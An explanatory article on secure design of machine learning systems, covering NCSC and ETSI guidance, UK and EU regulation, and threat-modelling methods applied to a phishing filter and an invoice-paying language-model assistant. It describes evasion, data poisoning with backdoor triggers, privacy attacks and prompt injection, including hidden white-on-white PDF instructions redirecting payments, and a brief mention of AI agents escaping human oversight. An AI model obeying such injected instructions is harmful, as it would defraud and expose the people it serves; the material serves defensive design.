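# Designing machine learning systems for security

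## What does it mean to design a machine learning system for security?

Machine learning (ML) is a way of making software in which a computer finds patterns in example data and applies them to new cases, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. The result is a model, a mathematical function whose adjustable numbers (its parameters) come from the data. Companies and governments use these models to filter email, flag fraudulent payments, read medical scans and answer questions in chat.

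Designing a machine learning (ML) system for security means looking for ways it could be attacked while it is still a plan, and changing the plan to address them. Engineers call the general approach "secure by design", which means treating security as a requirement from the first plan onwards instead of adding it after release. Attackers can reach an ML system through stolen passwords and faulty code, as with any software, but they can also alter the examples from which a model learns, or search for an input on which it errs. In August 2022 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's adviser on computer security, applied secure by design to ML in its *Principles for the security of machine learning*. The NCSC advises teams to look for vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that an attacker could use, "in your intended workflows or algorithms" before they build anything.

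### One workflow, from data to retirement

Suppose a company wants a filter that catches phishing emails, which trick staff into handing over passwords or money. The machine learning (ML) workflow is the series of steps that produce and run the filter's model.

The team first collects old messages from the company's mailboxes, adds a public collection of known phishing emails, and pays people to label each message "phishing" or "harmless". An algorithm then trains the model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters until the model's answers mostly agree with the labels. To evaluate the model, the team tests it on labelled messages kept out of training and counts its errors. If there are few enough, engineers deploy the model by connecting it to the mail server and adding a rule, such as quarantining any message with a score above 0.9.

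After that, the team collects the messages that staff report as missed and retrains the model on them, because phishing changes from month to month. Some years later the company replaces the filter. Retiring the old one includes deciding what to do with the training messages and the model file, since both may still contain traces of private correspondence.

Each step uses the output of the previous one, so mistakes carry over. An early labelling error, for example, affects the model's parameters, where nobody can recognize it as a wrong label. The NCSC therefore warns that vulnerabilities introduced during development propagate through the rest of a system's life.

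### What an attacker can damage, and how

Security specialists classify damage by whether it harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can learn a piece of information. An email filter loses it if an outsider can extract fragments of staff emails from the model. Integrity means that data and results are free of tampering. The filter loses it when an attacker gets a phishing message classified as harmless. Availability means that the system works when people need it. An attacker who makes the filter quarantine every genuine invoice has damaged availability, even though the servers are still running.

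The attacks specific to ML fall into a few classes.

- **Evasion** gives a trained model an input crafted to make it err, such as a phishing email that the sender rewords until its score drops below 0.9. The model stays exactly as it was, and the attacker may need nothing more than the ability to send messages and see which ones get through.
- **Poisoning** tampers with the training data or the model so that the model later misbehaves. An attacker who can slip messages into the monthly retraining might plant a backdoor, which is misbehaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as an odd phrase in the footer.
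- **Privacy attacks** draw information about a model's training data or its parameters from its outputs. With enough queries an attacker may be able to build a copy of the filter, or to work out whether a particular email was among the training examples.
- **Prompt injection** places text in a language model's input that the model treats as instructions, against the intention of its operator. If the company adds an assistant that summarises incoming mail, an email could contain a line telling the assistant to forward the last ten messages to a stranger.

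The second edition of the NCSC's guidance, *Machine learning principles*, classes prompt injection as evasion, alongside crafted inputs that fool classifiers. The grouping makes sense in that both attacks work through the input alone, but prompt injection can cause a different kind of damage. In the edition's example, a chat assistant gives an attacker access to its system instructions or private data, which is a loss of confidentiality.

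### Why secure software development is not enough

Most of the phishing filter is ordinary software. It runs on servers, depends on code libraries and stores its data on disks, and an attacker with an administrator's password can compromise it without knowing anything about ML. Loading a third party's model file can also let an attacker run programs on the machine, so international guidelines published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) advise developers to treat such models as untrusted code. The usual security practices (patched software, restricted access, logging, careful choice of suppliers) therefore remain necessary, and the NCSC presents its principles as an addition to them.

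They leave gaps, though, and the largest arises because the model learns its behaviour from data. A reviewer who reads the filter's source code finds the training procedure but not the rule that separates phishing from harmless mail, which is in the learned parameters. As the NCSC points out, whoever creates and labels the data therefore has direct influence on what the model does. A temporary labeller may have power over the product that a careful company would give only to a few programmers.

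Testing is difficult for a different reason. A tester of payroll software can compare each result with a specification of how to calculate the tax. Nobody has written down the correct answer for every possible email, and a company that could do so would have little need for ML. The team can instead estimate an average error rate. If *f* is the filter, *x* a message and *y* its correct label, the evaluation estimates the probability that *f(x)* ≠ *y* for messages drawn at random from the same source as the test set. An attacker, however, searches for any single phishing message that the filter passes, and can try as often as he likes. A filter that is right on 99 per cent of 10,000 test messages still errs on 100 of them, and the 99 per cent figure does not measure how hard it is to find more errors.

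Repairing a model also differs from repairing a conventional program, in which a developer finds the faulty lines, corrects them and sends out a patch. A model has no faulty lines to correct, so the team may have to trace the bad examples, remove them, retrain the model and repeat the evaluation, since retraining can change its answers on messages unrelated to the fault. The European standards body ETSI allows for this in its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which requires developers to provide customers with security patches only "where possible" and to have contingency plans for when they can't. ETSI also expects teams to discover poisoned data after training, if they discover it at all.

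This contrast has limits. Large conventional programs rarely have complete specifications either, and the operator of a phishing filter can often respond to a new attack within the hour by adding a simple rule outside the model, such as a block on the sender's domain. The NCSC recommends non-ML controls of this sort, but acknowledges that they may restrict the model so much that the system loses some of the benefit the company wanted from ML. A rule against one sender also leaves the weakness in the model for the next sender to exploit.

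### What the NCSC asked for

The 2022 principles came from red teaming a generic ML workflow, which means going through it step by step as an attacker would. As a result, their advice does not depend on the type of data or model. Much of it concerns the period before training.

Designing a machine learning system for security starts with developers' awareness of security. The NCSC observes that many ML practitioners do not know the vulnerabilities of the algorithms they use, and that data science courses often leave out security. It recommends that teams train their people on ML-specific attacks, make security reviews part of normal development and hold named people accountable for those reviews. The advice also covers staff who build models with low-code tools and do not think of themselves as programmers.

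Teams should then plan for the model's failure, using scenarios from the guidance. What would happen if the error rate suddenly rose because of an attack or a change in the world? How would anyone notice, given that "you can't rely on the ML model to do this itself"? What would the rest of the system do if the model stopped working as intended? For the phishing filter, the company needs a measure of error from outside the model, perhaps a weekly sample that a person checks by hand. It also has to choose whether mail flows through unfiltered or waits in a queue when the filter breaks. This choice trades integrity against availability, and is much easier to make in advance than during an incident.

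A team analyses the intended workflow and algorithm at the requirements stage, when it writes down what the system must do. According to the NCSC, how much each weakness of ML matters depends on the sources of the data, its sensitivity, the development and deployment environments, and the consequences of failure. Evasion is a major concern for the phishing filter because anyone can send an email, but it hardly matters for a model that sorts a museum's own photographs. In one example from the guidance, nobody controls the inputs and a loss of integrity would be catastrophic, so the team can require greater robustness and meet that requirement with adversarial training, in which the model also learns from inputs crafted to fool it.

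The NCSC argues that designing for security early lets a team avoid the work and disruption of fixing a system already in use. This is plausible, but the NCSC argues from principle and does not estimate how much work or disruption would be avoided.

The NCSC also advises developers to have people from different backgrounds review information about a system before publishing it, and weigh the benefit of publishing against the help it would give an attacker. If a company reveals which open-source model it adapted, for example, an attacker can download that model, develop an attack on it and then try the attack on the company's system. The NCSC does not advise secrecy as such, because shared findings also help defenders.

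The 2024 edition kept this material and gathered it under the heading "secure design".

| 2022 edition | 2024 edition | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Be aware of ML security vulnerabilities and model failure modes | 1.1 Raise awareness of ML threats and risks | Definitions of evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks |
| 1.2 Consider failure modes | 1.2 Model the threats to your system | Advice to write a high-level threat model and refine it during development |
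| 1.3 Understand what attackers can do with information about your system | 1.3 Minimise an adversary's knowledge | A warning about services built on open-source language models |
| 2.1 Consider your system's vulnerability to known ML threats | 1.4 Analyse vulnerabilities against inherent ML threats | A move from "requirements and development" to "secure design", and a link back to the threat model |

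The last row matters most. A threat model is a written account of what a system must protect, who might attack it and how, and what the team will do about it. In the 2022 guidance, the failure scenarios and the analysis of ML vulnerabilities were in separate parts. In the 2024 edition, a team drafts a threat model for the whole system (1.2), studies the relevant ML attacks (1.4), and then revises the draft. The worked example also changed, from adversarial training to a chat assistant vulnerable to prompt injection. The NCSC suggests filtering user input and limiting the sensitive data that the model can access. Limiting the data would still help if an injection succeeded.

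The NCSC states in both editions that the principles are not an assurance framework for grading a system and "do not provide a checklist". It wants informed judgement in proportion to the risk, partly because many published defences are imperfect or have never been used outside the laboratory. This makes the guidance adaptable, but a customer cannot ask a supplier for proof of compliance with it. Both editions also exclude reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, on the ground that it is developed differently. This omission has become awkward because developers of chat assistants commonly use reinforcement learning for part of the training, and the second edition discusses attacks on such systems without specifically covering that stage.

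### From guidance to a European standard

In November 2023 the NCSC and partner agencies abroad issued the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, the international guidelines mentioned earlier. They cover all types of ML and divide a system's life into secure design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. The 2024 edition of the NCSC's principles supports them in more detail.

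A company that buys a phishing filter usually cannot inspect the training data or judge the model. The Guidelines, from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, therefore say that the provider of a component should be responsible for the security of users further down the supply chain. The provider should make the safest setting the default. If risks remain, the provider should tell users what they are and how to use the component securely. The Guidelines also recommend that designers start by asking whether the task calls for AI, and that they restrict what a model may do when it can trigger actions such as changing files.

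The British government followed in January 2025 with a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, intended as the basis for an international standard. ETSI published a technical specification that April and adopted a revised version as a European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December.

ETSI sets out 13 principles in five phases: four for secure design, five for development, one for deployment, two for maintenance and one for the end of life. The first nine apply largely before a system reaches its users. The provisions assign duties to developers, to system operators (who deploy and maintain a system) and to data custodians (who control permissions for the data and its integrity). The company that built its own phishing filter would be both developer and system operator. The provisions do not cover academics who build systems only for research.

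ETSI's language is firmer than the NCSC's. Its drafting rules use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. An organisation's "cyber security training programme shall include AI security content", fitted to the roles of its staff, and developers must receive "training in secure coding and system design techniques specific to AI development". The standard also states: "Developers and System Operators shall analyse threats and manage security risks to their systems." The next sentence uses "should": "Threat modelling should include regular reviews and updates and address AI-specific attacks". ETSI's examples are data poisoning and two privacy attacks, model inversion (inferring sensitive training data from outputs) and membership inference (finding out whether a given record was in the training set). Read literally, the standard requires a company to analyse threats but only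 recommends that it include these attacks.

A neighbouring provision makes that reading hard to exploit, because it requires designs that "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". Read literally, this requirement goes beyond what anyone can promise. The NCSC holds that complete security against attackers will never be possible, and ETSI notes that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. An assessor will presumably have to judge whether a team has taken reasonable measures against known attacks. ETSI has a companion document on assessing conformity, which is the main departure from the NCSC's approach because a supplier can now claim to meet ETSI's text and a customer can have that claim checked.

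### Who is obliged to do any of this

The NCSC's principles, the 2023 Guidelines, the British Code and the ETSI standard are all voluntary. The ETSI standard's "shall" provisions bind only those who choose to claim conformity. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards, but that deadline placed no duty on developers. Contracts may spread the standard further than law does, because an organisation that follows it must carry out due diligence on its external providers and should ensure that they adhere to it as well. A large customer can therefore in effect impose it on a small supplier.

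Binding duties come from legislation. Data protection law already covers the staff emails in the phishing filter's training set. For systems that it classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring, the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 also requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity. Article 15, which sets this requirement, lists data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality among the threats to address. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). An office phishing filter would probably not count as high-risk. ETSI loosely matches its roles to those in the Act. Developers can be "providers" in the legal sense, system operators can be "deployers", and an operator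 who changes a system can become a provider.

The United Kingdom has no equivalent act. Its main measure is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced in November 2025 to update the 2018 rules for essential services. Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the organisations the Bill would bring under the rules: medium and large data centres, managed service providers, companies that control large electrical loads, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. They would have to meet security standards, give notice of significant incidents within 24 hours and report on them within 72. The rules would apply to a developer of ML systems only if it belongs to one of these groups.

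AI entered the Bill late. In a press release of 12 October 2026, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office promised to "explore" strengthening the Bill against AI risks, including autonomous systems that escape human oversight, and to look at how organisations could report near misses. A day later, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) presented the amendments as settled, which went further than the release. An amendment followed on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it would help the government learn how AI security incidents occur, with secondary legislation and an industry consultation to come.

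In *Cyber security*, an opinion column, Miller, who is from a security firm, described the clause as a power to gather information after an incident that results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. He objected that a company cannot lose oversight it never had, and that organisations would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. His firm has a commercial interest in closer monitoring, but his objection is fair if he describes the clause accurately, because a duty to explain an incident puts only indirect pressure on anyone to analyse a workflow before building it. The Bill was also not yet law at the end of November 2026, though the government still planned to pass it, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears as Andy Burnham Calls*.

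## How is a planned workflow searched for weaknesses?

Designers usually search a plan for weaknesses by drawing up a threat model. *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) describes the process through four questions from Shostack, who led threat modelling at Microsoft. A team asks what it is building, what can go wrong, what it will do about that, and whether it has done a good enough job.

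The search can begin once the team has a rough sketch of the components. A goal such as "protect the suppliers' bank details" is too vague to analyse until the team knows which server holds the details and which programs read them. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) recommends starting at this point, when the team can still revise the design in response to the threats it finds.

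### An invoice assistant on paper

Suppose a company is planning an assistant for its accounts department. Suppliers email their invoices as PDF files. The assistant, a language model, reads each invoice, scores it for fraud and proposes a payment, which a clerk approves or refuses. The team downloads the model from a public website and retrains it every month on the clerks' corrections.

The team first lists its assets, the things it wants to protect. These are the money in the company's account, the suppliers' bank details and prices, the model and its training data, and the ability to pay on time. Practitioners disagree about whether to begin here. A post on Shostack + Friends Blog criticises threat models that start with assets and likely attackers as dated, and recommends starting with the four questions. The choice hardly matters for a system this small, because the list is short and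 the team can add to it later.

Next the team draws a data-flow diagram, which shows how information moves through the system. The diagram has four kinds of element: external entities (people and systems outside the team's control), processes (running programs), data stores, and the data flows between them. The external entities here are the sender of an invoice, the clerk, the website that supplies the base model, and the bank. The four processes are an intake program that turns emails into text, the assistant, a payment tool and a monthly retraining job. Three stores hold the supplier register, the training file and the saved models. Fifteen flows connect them:

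- An invoice goes from the sender to the intake program and on to the assistant, which looks up the supplier in the register. The assistant passes its score and a proposed payment to the payment tool. The tool shows them to the clerk, receives the clerk's decision, sends approved payments to the bank, and emails the sender a reply of "accepted" or "on hold".
- The assistant writes each invoice into the training file with a verdict of "fraud" or "genuine". A clerk who disagrees overwrites the verdict. At the end of the month the retraining job reads the file.
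- The base model goes from the website to the model store. The retraining job loads a model from the store and saves the new version there, and the assistant loads that version.

The NCSC suggests documenting the model as one component of the wider system and recording the model's inputs, outputs and limitations, such as how uncertain its answers are. The team can write these notes beside the assistant on the diagram.

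It then marks the trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. Two are obvious, because anyone can email the intake program and a stranger made the downloaded model. Two more are inside the company and easier to overlook. One is between the assistant and the payment tool. The assistant has just read a stranger's text when it proposes a payment, so the proposal is no more trustworthy than the email. The other is at the training file, where the clerks' everyday decisions become training data and a mistake or a lie can affect next month's model.

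### Going through the elements with STRIDE

The best-known aid for finding threats is STRIDE, developed at Microsoft. Its letters stand for six kinds of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering (changing data without permission), repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service (making something unavailable) and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have).

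Which of the six kinds of threat analysts look for depends on the type of element. In the version that Scandariato and colleagues studied, analysts check external entities for spoofing and repudiation, flows and stores for tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and processes for all six. The invoice assistant has 4 external entities, 15 flows, 3 stores and 4 processes, which gives 4 × 2 + 15 × 3 + 3 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 86 combinations to consider. A catalogue of 12 "threat trees" breaks each kind of threat down into concrete cases. Analysts save time by treating similar elements as one, and they discard threats that contradict their written assumptions.

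The team might write down these six threats, among others:

| Kind of threat | Element | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Sender | A fraudster sends an invoice in a regular supplier's name with his own bank account on it |
| Tampering | Training file | Someone with a clerk's password changes "fraud" to "genuine" on one firm's invoices, and the next model learns to let that firm through |
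| Repudiation | Clerk | A clerk who approved a false invoice denies it, and no record shows who did |
| Information disclosure | Reply to the sender | The immediate "accepted" or "on hold" shows a fraudster which wordings get through |
| Denial of service | Intake program | Thousands of 500-page attachments block the queue, and genuine invoices fall overdue |
| Elevation of privilege | Assistant | White text on a white page tells the assistant to propose a payment to another account, so an outsider gains the assistant's powers |

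Each entry needs enough detail for someone to act on it. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti write in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions* that a useful description identifies the design flaw, proposes a remedy, explains why the threat matters, and fits the system at hand. An entry that only reads "tampering with a data store" meets none of these criteria.

STRIDE helps a team notice ordinary faults, such as the missing record of approvals, that it could easily forget while preoccupied with the model. It is less helpful against a fraudster who invoices under his own name and rewords the text until the fraud score drops, because he has impersonated nobody and altered only his own invoice. STRIDE's six threat categories give little help to an analyst who doesn't already know about this kind of attack, called evasion, though one who does can fit it into them. Partly for this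 reason, the NCSC wants people with ML expertise and people who know the wider system to work on the design together.

### Aids made for machine learning

*STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) keeps the six threats but redefines the security properties those threats violate. It defines a model's availability as giving useful outputs that are "clearly distinguishable from random noise", and authorisation as letting only authorised parties present inputs to the model and receive its outputs. Anyone can email the invoice assistant, so it violates authorisation by design, and the team has to decide how to handle inputs from strangers.

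Their definition of confidentiality is more mathematical. Let *f* be the labelled training set, *e* one entry in it, and *F* the model trained on *f*. Let *F′* be a second model trained on *f* − {*e*} + {*r*}, where *r* is a random entry. *F* is confidential if an observer can infer the same information about *e* from *F* as from *F′*. For the assistant, this would mean that a supplier who sends it invoices cannot discover a competitor's prices that appear in the training file. The definition sets a goal for the design, but nobody can tell from a diagram whether a model will meet it.

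An analyst using STRIDE-AI asks how the data at each stage of the workflow could fail. That includes the validation data, the labelled examples that developers use to check a model during training and to decide when to stop. Mauri and Damiani warn that changing even one of these examples may cause a false rise in error and end the training too soon. If the invoice team sets aside part of its training file for validation, an attacker with access to the file could alter only that part, a threat that is not among the six in the table.

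The worked case concerns a renewable energy company whose model predicts equipment failures from sensor readings. Devices at the power stations sign the readings digitally, which prevents an attacker from inserting false ones. But the company adds the labels later, on its own platform, so the signatures do not stop anyone from flipping the labels. A team that wrote "readings are signed" next to the tampering threat and looked no further would have missed this. The case shows how the method works but does not measure how many threats analysts find with it.

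*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020), from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), divides a generic ML system into nine components: raw data, dataset assembly, datasets, learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, model, inference algorithm and outputs. It lists 78 risks across these components and highlights a top ten. A team can match its own system to the nine components and review the risks under each.

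Many of these risks can arise without an attacker. One is looping, in which a model's outputs become part of its training data. McGraw and colleagues give the example of Google Translate, which reportedly trained on web pages it had translated. The invoice system contains a similar loop. Clerks correct only the errors they notice, so a fraud that both they and the assistant miss enters the training file as "genuine" and makes the next model more likely to miss the same kind of fraud.

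McGraw and colleagues also tell engineers to consider what fraction of the training data an attacker can control. In the invoice system, a fraudster outside the company can poison the training data by sending many small false invoices that nobody checks, because the loop adds them as training examples with wrong labels. The list also includes metadata. The model might learn to recognise fraud by the name of the program that created the PDF, which a fraudster can easily change.

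The list has practical drawbacks. In *Threat Model Thursday*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, the reviewer objected that some entries overlap, such as data confidentiality and data storage, and that others are too dissimilar, since some describe what attackers do and others describe what goes wrong or the consequences. The reviewer thought the list was more useful as an analysis than as a tool for doing analysis, and suspected it would suit specialists in ML security better than ML engineers or general security staff.

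BIML adapted its work to language models in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* (January 2024), which identifies 81 risks and again singles out ten. The invoice team would do better to start from this later list, since its assistant is a language model. BIML offers the list as a baseline and still expects teams to examine their own design in detail.

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks, published by the American non-profit MITRE. According to the NCSC, it contains tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies based on real-world observation, red-team demonstrations and academic research. A tactic is an attacker's goal at some stage of an attack, such as learning about the target, and a technique is a way of achieving it.

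ATLAS is most useful for seeing how separate steps combine into an attack. A fraudster might learn from a job advertisement which base model the company uses, download a copy and practise hiding instructions in PDFs. He could then send a test invoice for £40 and use the automatic reply to improve the next one. A team checking one element at a time might dismiss each step as harmless. The case studies can also help persuade a manager who doubts that anyone would go to such trouble. However, because ATLAS catalogues general techniques, it is less likely to reveal a fault specific to one design, such as the loop in the training file.

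*Why PHANTOM-B?* similarly argues against relying on lists of common vulnerabilities, which "cannot tell you how your specific architecture will fail". It promotes PHANTOM-B, a set of eight threats to language-model systems that a team can use, like STRIDE, to examine its own design. The claims that PHANTOM-B is useful come from its makers.

### Where different attacks meet

The NCSC brought in an ML specialist from Roke, a British technology contractor, to help its staff red team the generic workflow behind its 2022 principles. They first mapped the stages of an ML system's life at which each type of attack needs access, then attacked the workflow to find its most vulnerable parts.

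The red team found that many different kinds of attack need access to the same vulnerable points, so protecting those points should protect a system against a wide range of attacks. The team wrote the principles around these points and listed the attacks that could exploit each point. Roke then tried the principles on other projects, including a model that detects cancerous growths in CT scans. Roke is a contractor describing its own work. Its account does not give the number of attacks or list the shared points, so readers cannot judge how much the attacks overlapped.

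In the invoice assistant example, the impostor, the hidden instruction, the flood of attachments, the reworded invoice and the small unchecked invoices all require only the company's email address. Changing the verdicts and altering the validation data both require access to the training file. The finding is more useful for the training file, because few people need that file and the company can restrict access to it. The company cannot close the mailbox to strangers without giving up much of the service, so it needs a defence at the boundary between the assistant and the payment tool.

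### Writing requirements that someone can test

A threat model affects the finished system only if the threats lead to requirements, and a tester must be able to tell whether the system meets them. "The assistant shall resist malicious instructions" is a poor requirement because no series of tests could establish it. The invoice team could write these two instead:

1. "The payment tool shall reject any proposed payment to a bank account that differs from the one in the supplier register. The assistant shall have no permission to change the register."
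2. "The retraining job shall use an invoice only if a clerk has confirmed its verdict with a digital signature that covers the invoice and the verdict together. A change from 'fraud' to 'genuine' shall need a second clerk's signature."

The first requirement addresses the hidden instruction and the impostor. To test it, the team bypasses the assistant and gives the payment tool 100 proposals for accounts that are not in the register. The system passes if the tool rejects all 100 and the assistant's attempts to edit the register also fail. The result does not depend on how well the model resists the instruction. The requirement does not stop a registered supplier from overcharging, and the company still needs a safe procedure for real suppliers who change banks.

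The second deals with false verdicts and also breaks the loop, because the assistant's unconfirmed verdicts no longer reach the retraining job. Testers take a copy of the training file, flip 50 signed verdicts, add 50 invoices that no clerk has confirmed, and add 50 changes to "genuine" with only one signature. The retraining job must leave out all 150. Signing the invoice and verdict together avoids the gap in the energy company's design. The rule makes more work for the clerks and probably leaves fewer training examples, and two dishonest clerks could still defeat it.

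A team can record each threat as a "misuse case", a structured description of what the attacker does and where the design could prevent or detect the attack. If the team cannot deal with every threat at once, it ranks them by likelihood and harm.

### How many threats do analysts miss?

Shostack's last question, whether the team has done well enough, is hard to answer because the team has no complete list of threats to check its own against. Scandariato and colleagues made such a list for an online newspaper system by deciding which threats in the STRIDE catalogue applied to it. Over three years, they asked 57 master's students in computer science, in teams of three to five, to analyse the system with STRIDE, and marked the teams' reports against the list.

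They calculated precision, the share of reported threats that are correct, as TP / (TP + FP), and recall, the share of existing threats that a team reports, as TP / (TP + FN). TP is the number of correct threats in a report, FP is the number of incorrect ones, and FN is the number that the team missed.

| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Students (teams) | 41 (10) | 16 (4) |
| Security controls in the system | None | Authentication and authorisation |
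| Average diagram size | 14.3 elements | 47.25 elements |
| Average effort per team | 25.1 hours | 73.75 hours |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Recall | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Correct threats per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |

About four in five of the reported threats were correct, but the teams missed roughly two-thirds of the threats on the researchers' list. The rate of 1.8 an hour excludes the time teams spent documenting their findings, and including that time halves it. Results ranged from one team that found 53 threats and missed 2 to another that found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more. Most students considered STRIDE easy or of normal difficulty and did not seem to realise how much they had missed. Teams that found the search harder tended to do better.

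These figures depend on the researchers' catalogue of threats. A threat counted as correct only if it matched an entry, so an original idea could count as an error. In such a test, the invoice team would get no credit for discovering the loop in its training file unless someone had already added loops to the catalogue. Professionals might also do better than students, although these students had three two-and-a-half-hour lectures on the subject, while Scandariato and colleagues cite a report that most practitioners at Microsoft had at most two hours of training.

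The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much STRIDE helped, but some of its evidence is encouraging. In the third year, the teams wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, every team neglected authentication (establishing who someone is), even though it was explicitly part of the assignment. Afterwards, they required hard-to-guess credentials and time limits on sessions, and often considered how customers could tell the genuine site from a fake. Some of the improvement may have come from knowing the system better.

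A common complaint about STRIDE is the amount of work it takes. Scandariato and colleagues estimate that a single analyst who examined every element separately would need up to 7 working days for the smallest diagram in the first two years, and up to 26 days for the largest, which had 26 elements, as many as the invoice assistant's diagram. They cite a practitioner, Dhillon, who also criticised the amount of work and developed a method that checks a diagram for 35 known patterns instead. He reported that it found threats as effectively in less time across 30 industrial projects, but his evidence was anecdotal.

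Considering risk earlier may help a team use its time better. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019), an industrial case study, compared a technique that assesses risk at the start with one that assesses it at the end. Productivity did not differ, but participants who assessed risk first found twice as many high-priority threats. Those who assessed it last found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. A recall figure that counts every threat equally would not show this difference.

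### Threat models drafted by language models

A language model can draft a threat model from a description of the system, which could save much of this work. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on two applications deliberately built with known flaws. One was a cloud application with 7 flaws, and the other was a mock bank with 63, including 10 in its AI customer-support assistant. The researchers gave each tool a diagram and description of the application, and an expert judged how many of the flaws were covered by the threats it listed.

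ThreMoLIA's developers compared it with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which uses STRIDE. ThreMoLIA gives the language model GPT-5 access to several threat catalogues, including ATLAS. Microsoft's tool covered 35 of the 63 flaws in the bank example and none of the 10 in the bank's AI assistant. ThreMoLIA covered 46 flaws in its simplest configuration, 54 with extra documentation and 52 after a further round of documentation. Merging the last two results gave 58. ThreMoLIA's best configurations covered all 10 AI flaws. *ThreMoLIA* (2025), an earlier paper about the tool, had warned that ordinary software security practices were likely to overlook threats specific to ML.

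The test favours ThreMoLIA in several ways. Its developers ran the comparison, and its best score combined two configurations, while Microsoft's tool ran once. The score also doesn't penalise irrelevant threats, so a tool that listed every imaginable threat would do very well. The applications may have been in GPT-5's training data, although the researchers renamed them to reduce this risk. Still, Microsoft's tool failed on the AI flaws. Such tools derive threats from a fixed library, so a company that relies on one for an ML system should check what the library contains.

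Language models did less well in a study that compared them with people. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) examined 56 threat models that six tools produced for two applications with biometric authentication. The tools performed poorly when measured against lists of threats by novice and expert analysts, especially on expert-level threats. An expert's list may be a harder standard than the known flaws of a practice application. The researchers also matched the threats with software, which may have missed some equivalents that a person would recognise.

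*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested o1, o3 and Sonnet on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats, and similarly found that their output lacked the depth and reliability of expert work. The models did speed up drafting, and they produced some plausible threats that were missing from the reference data.

Language models have also made mistakes at the simpler task of sorting threats into STRIDE's categories. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), the best of five models reached 72 per cent accuracy on threats to 5G mobile networks. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) tested 52 configurations of eight models on 5G threats. They found that larger models generally did better, but not consistently or by enough for reliable threat modelling. Newer models may well score higher. Sorting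 threats also matters less than finding them, because a threat in the wrong category can still lead to the right requirement.

Users may like these tools even if the tools miss many threats. *Auspex* (2025) reports that experts who tried the drafting assistant of that name mostly agreed that it improved the experience of threat modelling. The post on Shostack + Friends Blog called one machine-written threat model "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert". This is a serious problem for ML teams without a security specialist, because they have the most to gain from a draft but are the least able to notice what it lacks.

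Such a team can reduce the risk by writing its own list of threats before looking at the machine's, then investigating where the two differ. In the test by Adamov and colleagues, two sets of results combined covered four more of the bank's flaws than the better set alone, so a second attempt can be worthwhile even when the first looks thorough.

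## Which weaknesses come from the learning algorithm itself?

Some threats to the invoice assistant would remain even if its programmers made no mistakes and nobody stole a password, because they come from how a model learns from examples and turns an input into an answer. A patch can't remove them, but a designer can often estimate before training how serious they will be.

### Small changes that add up

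The simplest fraud detector is a linear model. It describes each invoice by a list of numbers known as features, such as the amount, the days until payment is due and how often certain words occur. It multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results. If *x* is the list of *n* features, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant, the score is

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

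and the detector stops any invoice that scores above zero.

Suppose a fraudster can change each feature by at most *e*. Changing feature *i* by an amount *d* changes the score by *wᵢd*. To lower the score as far as possible, he reduces every feature that has a positive weight by *e* and increases every feature that has a negative weight by *e*. Each change then lowers the score by *e*|*wᵢ*|, and the total is

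e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With *e* = 0.05 and weights of size 0.1, the score falls by 0.5 for 100 features and by 5 for 1,000. A detector with 100 features would still stop an invoice that scored 3, but one with 1,000 would let it through, even though no feature had changed by more than 0.05.

Random changes of the same size do far less damage because most of them cancel out. If the fraudster tossed a coin to choose the direction of each change, the typical shift over 1,000 features would be 0.05 × 0.1 × √1,000, or about 0.16. A model that handles blurred scans and typing errors well can therefore still fail against an attacker.

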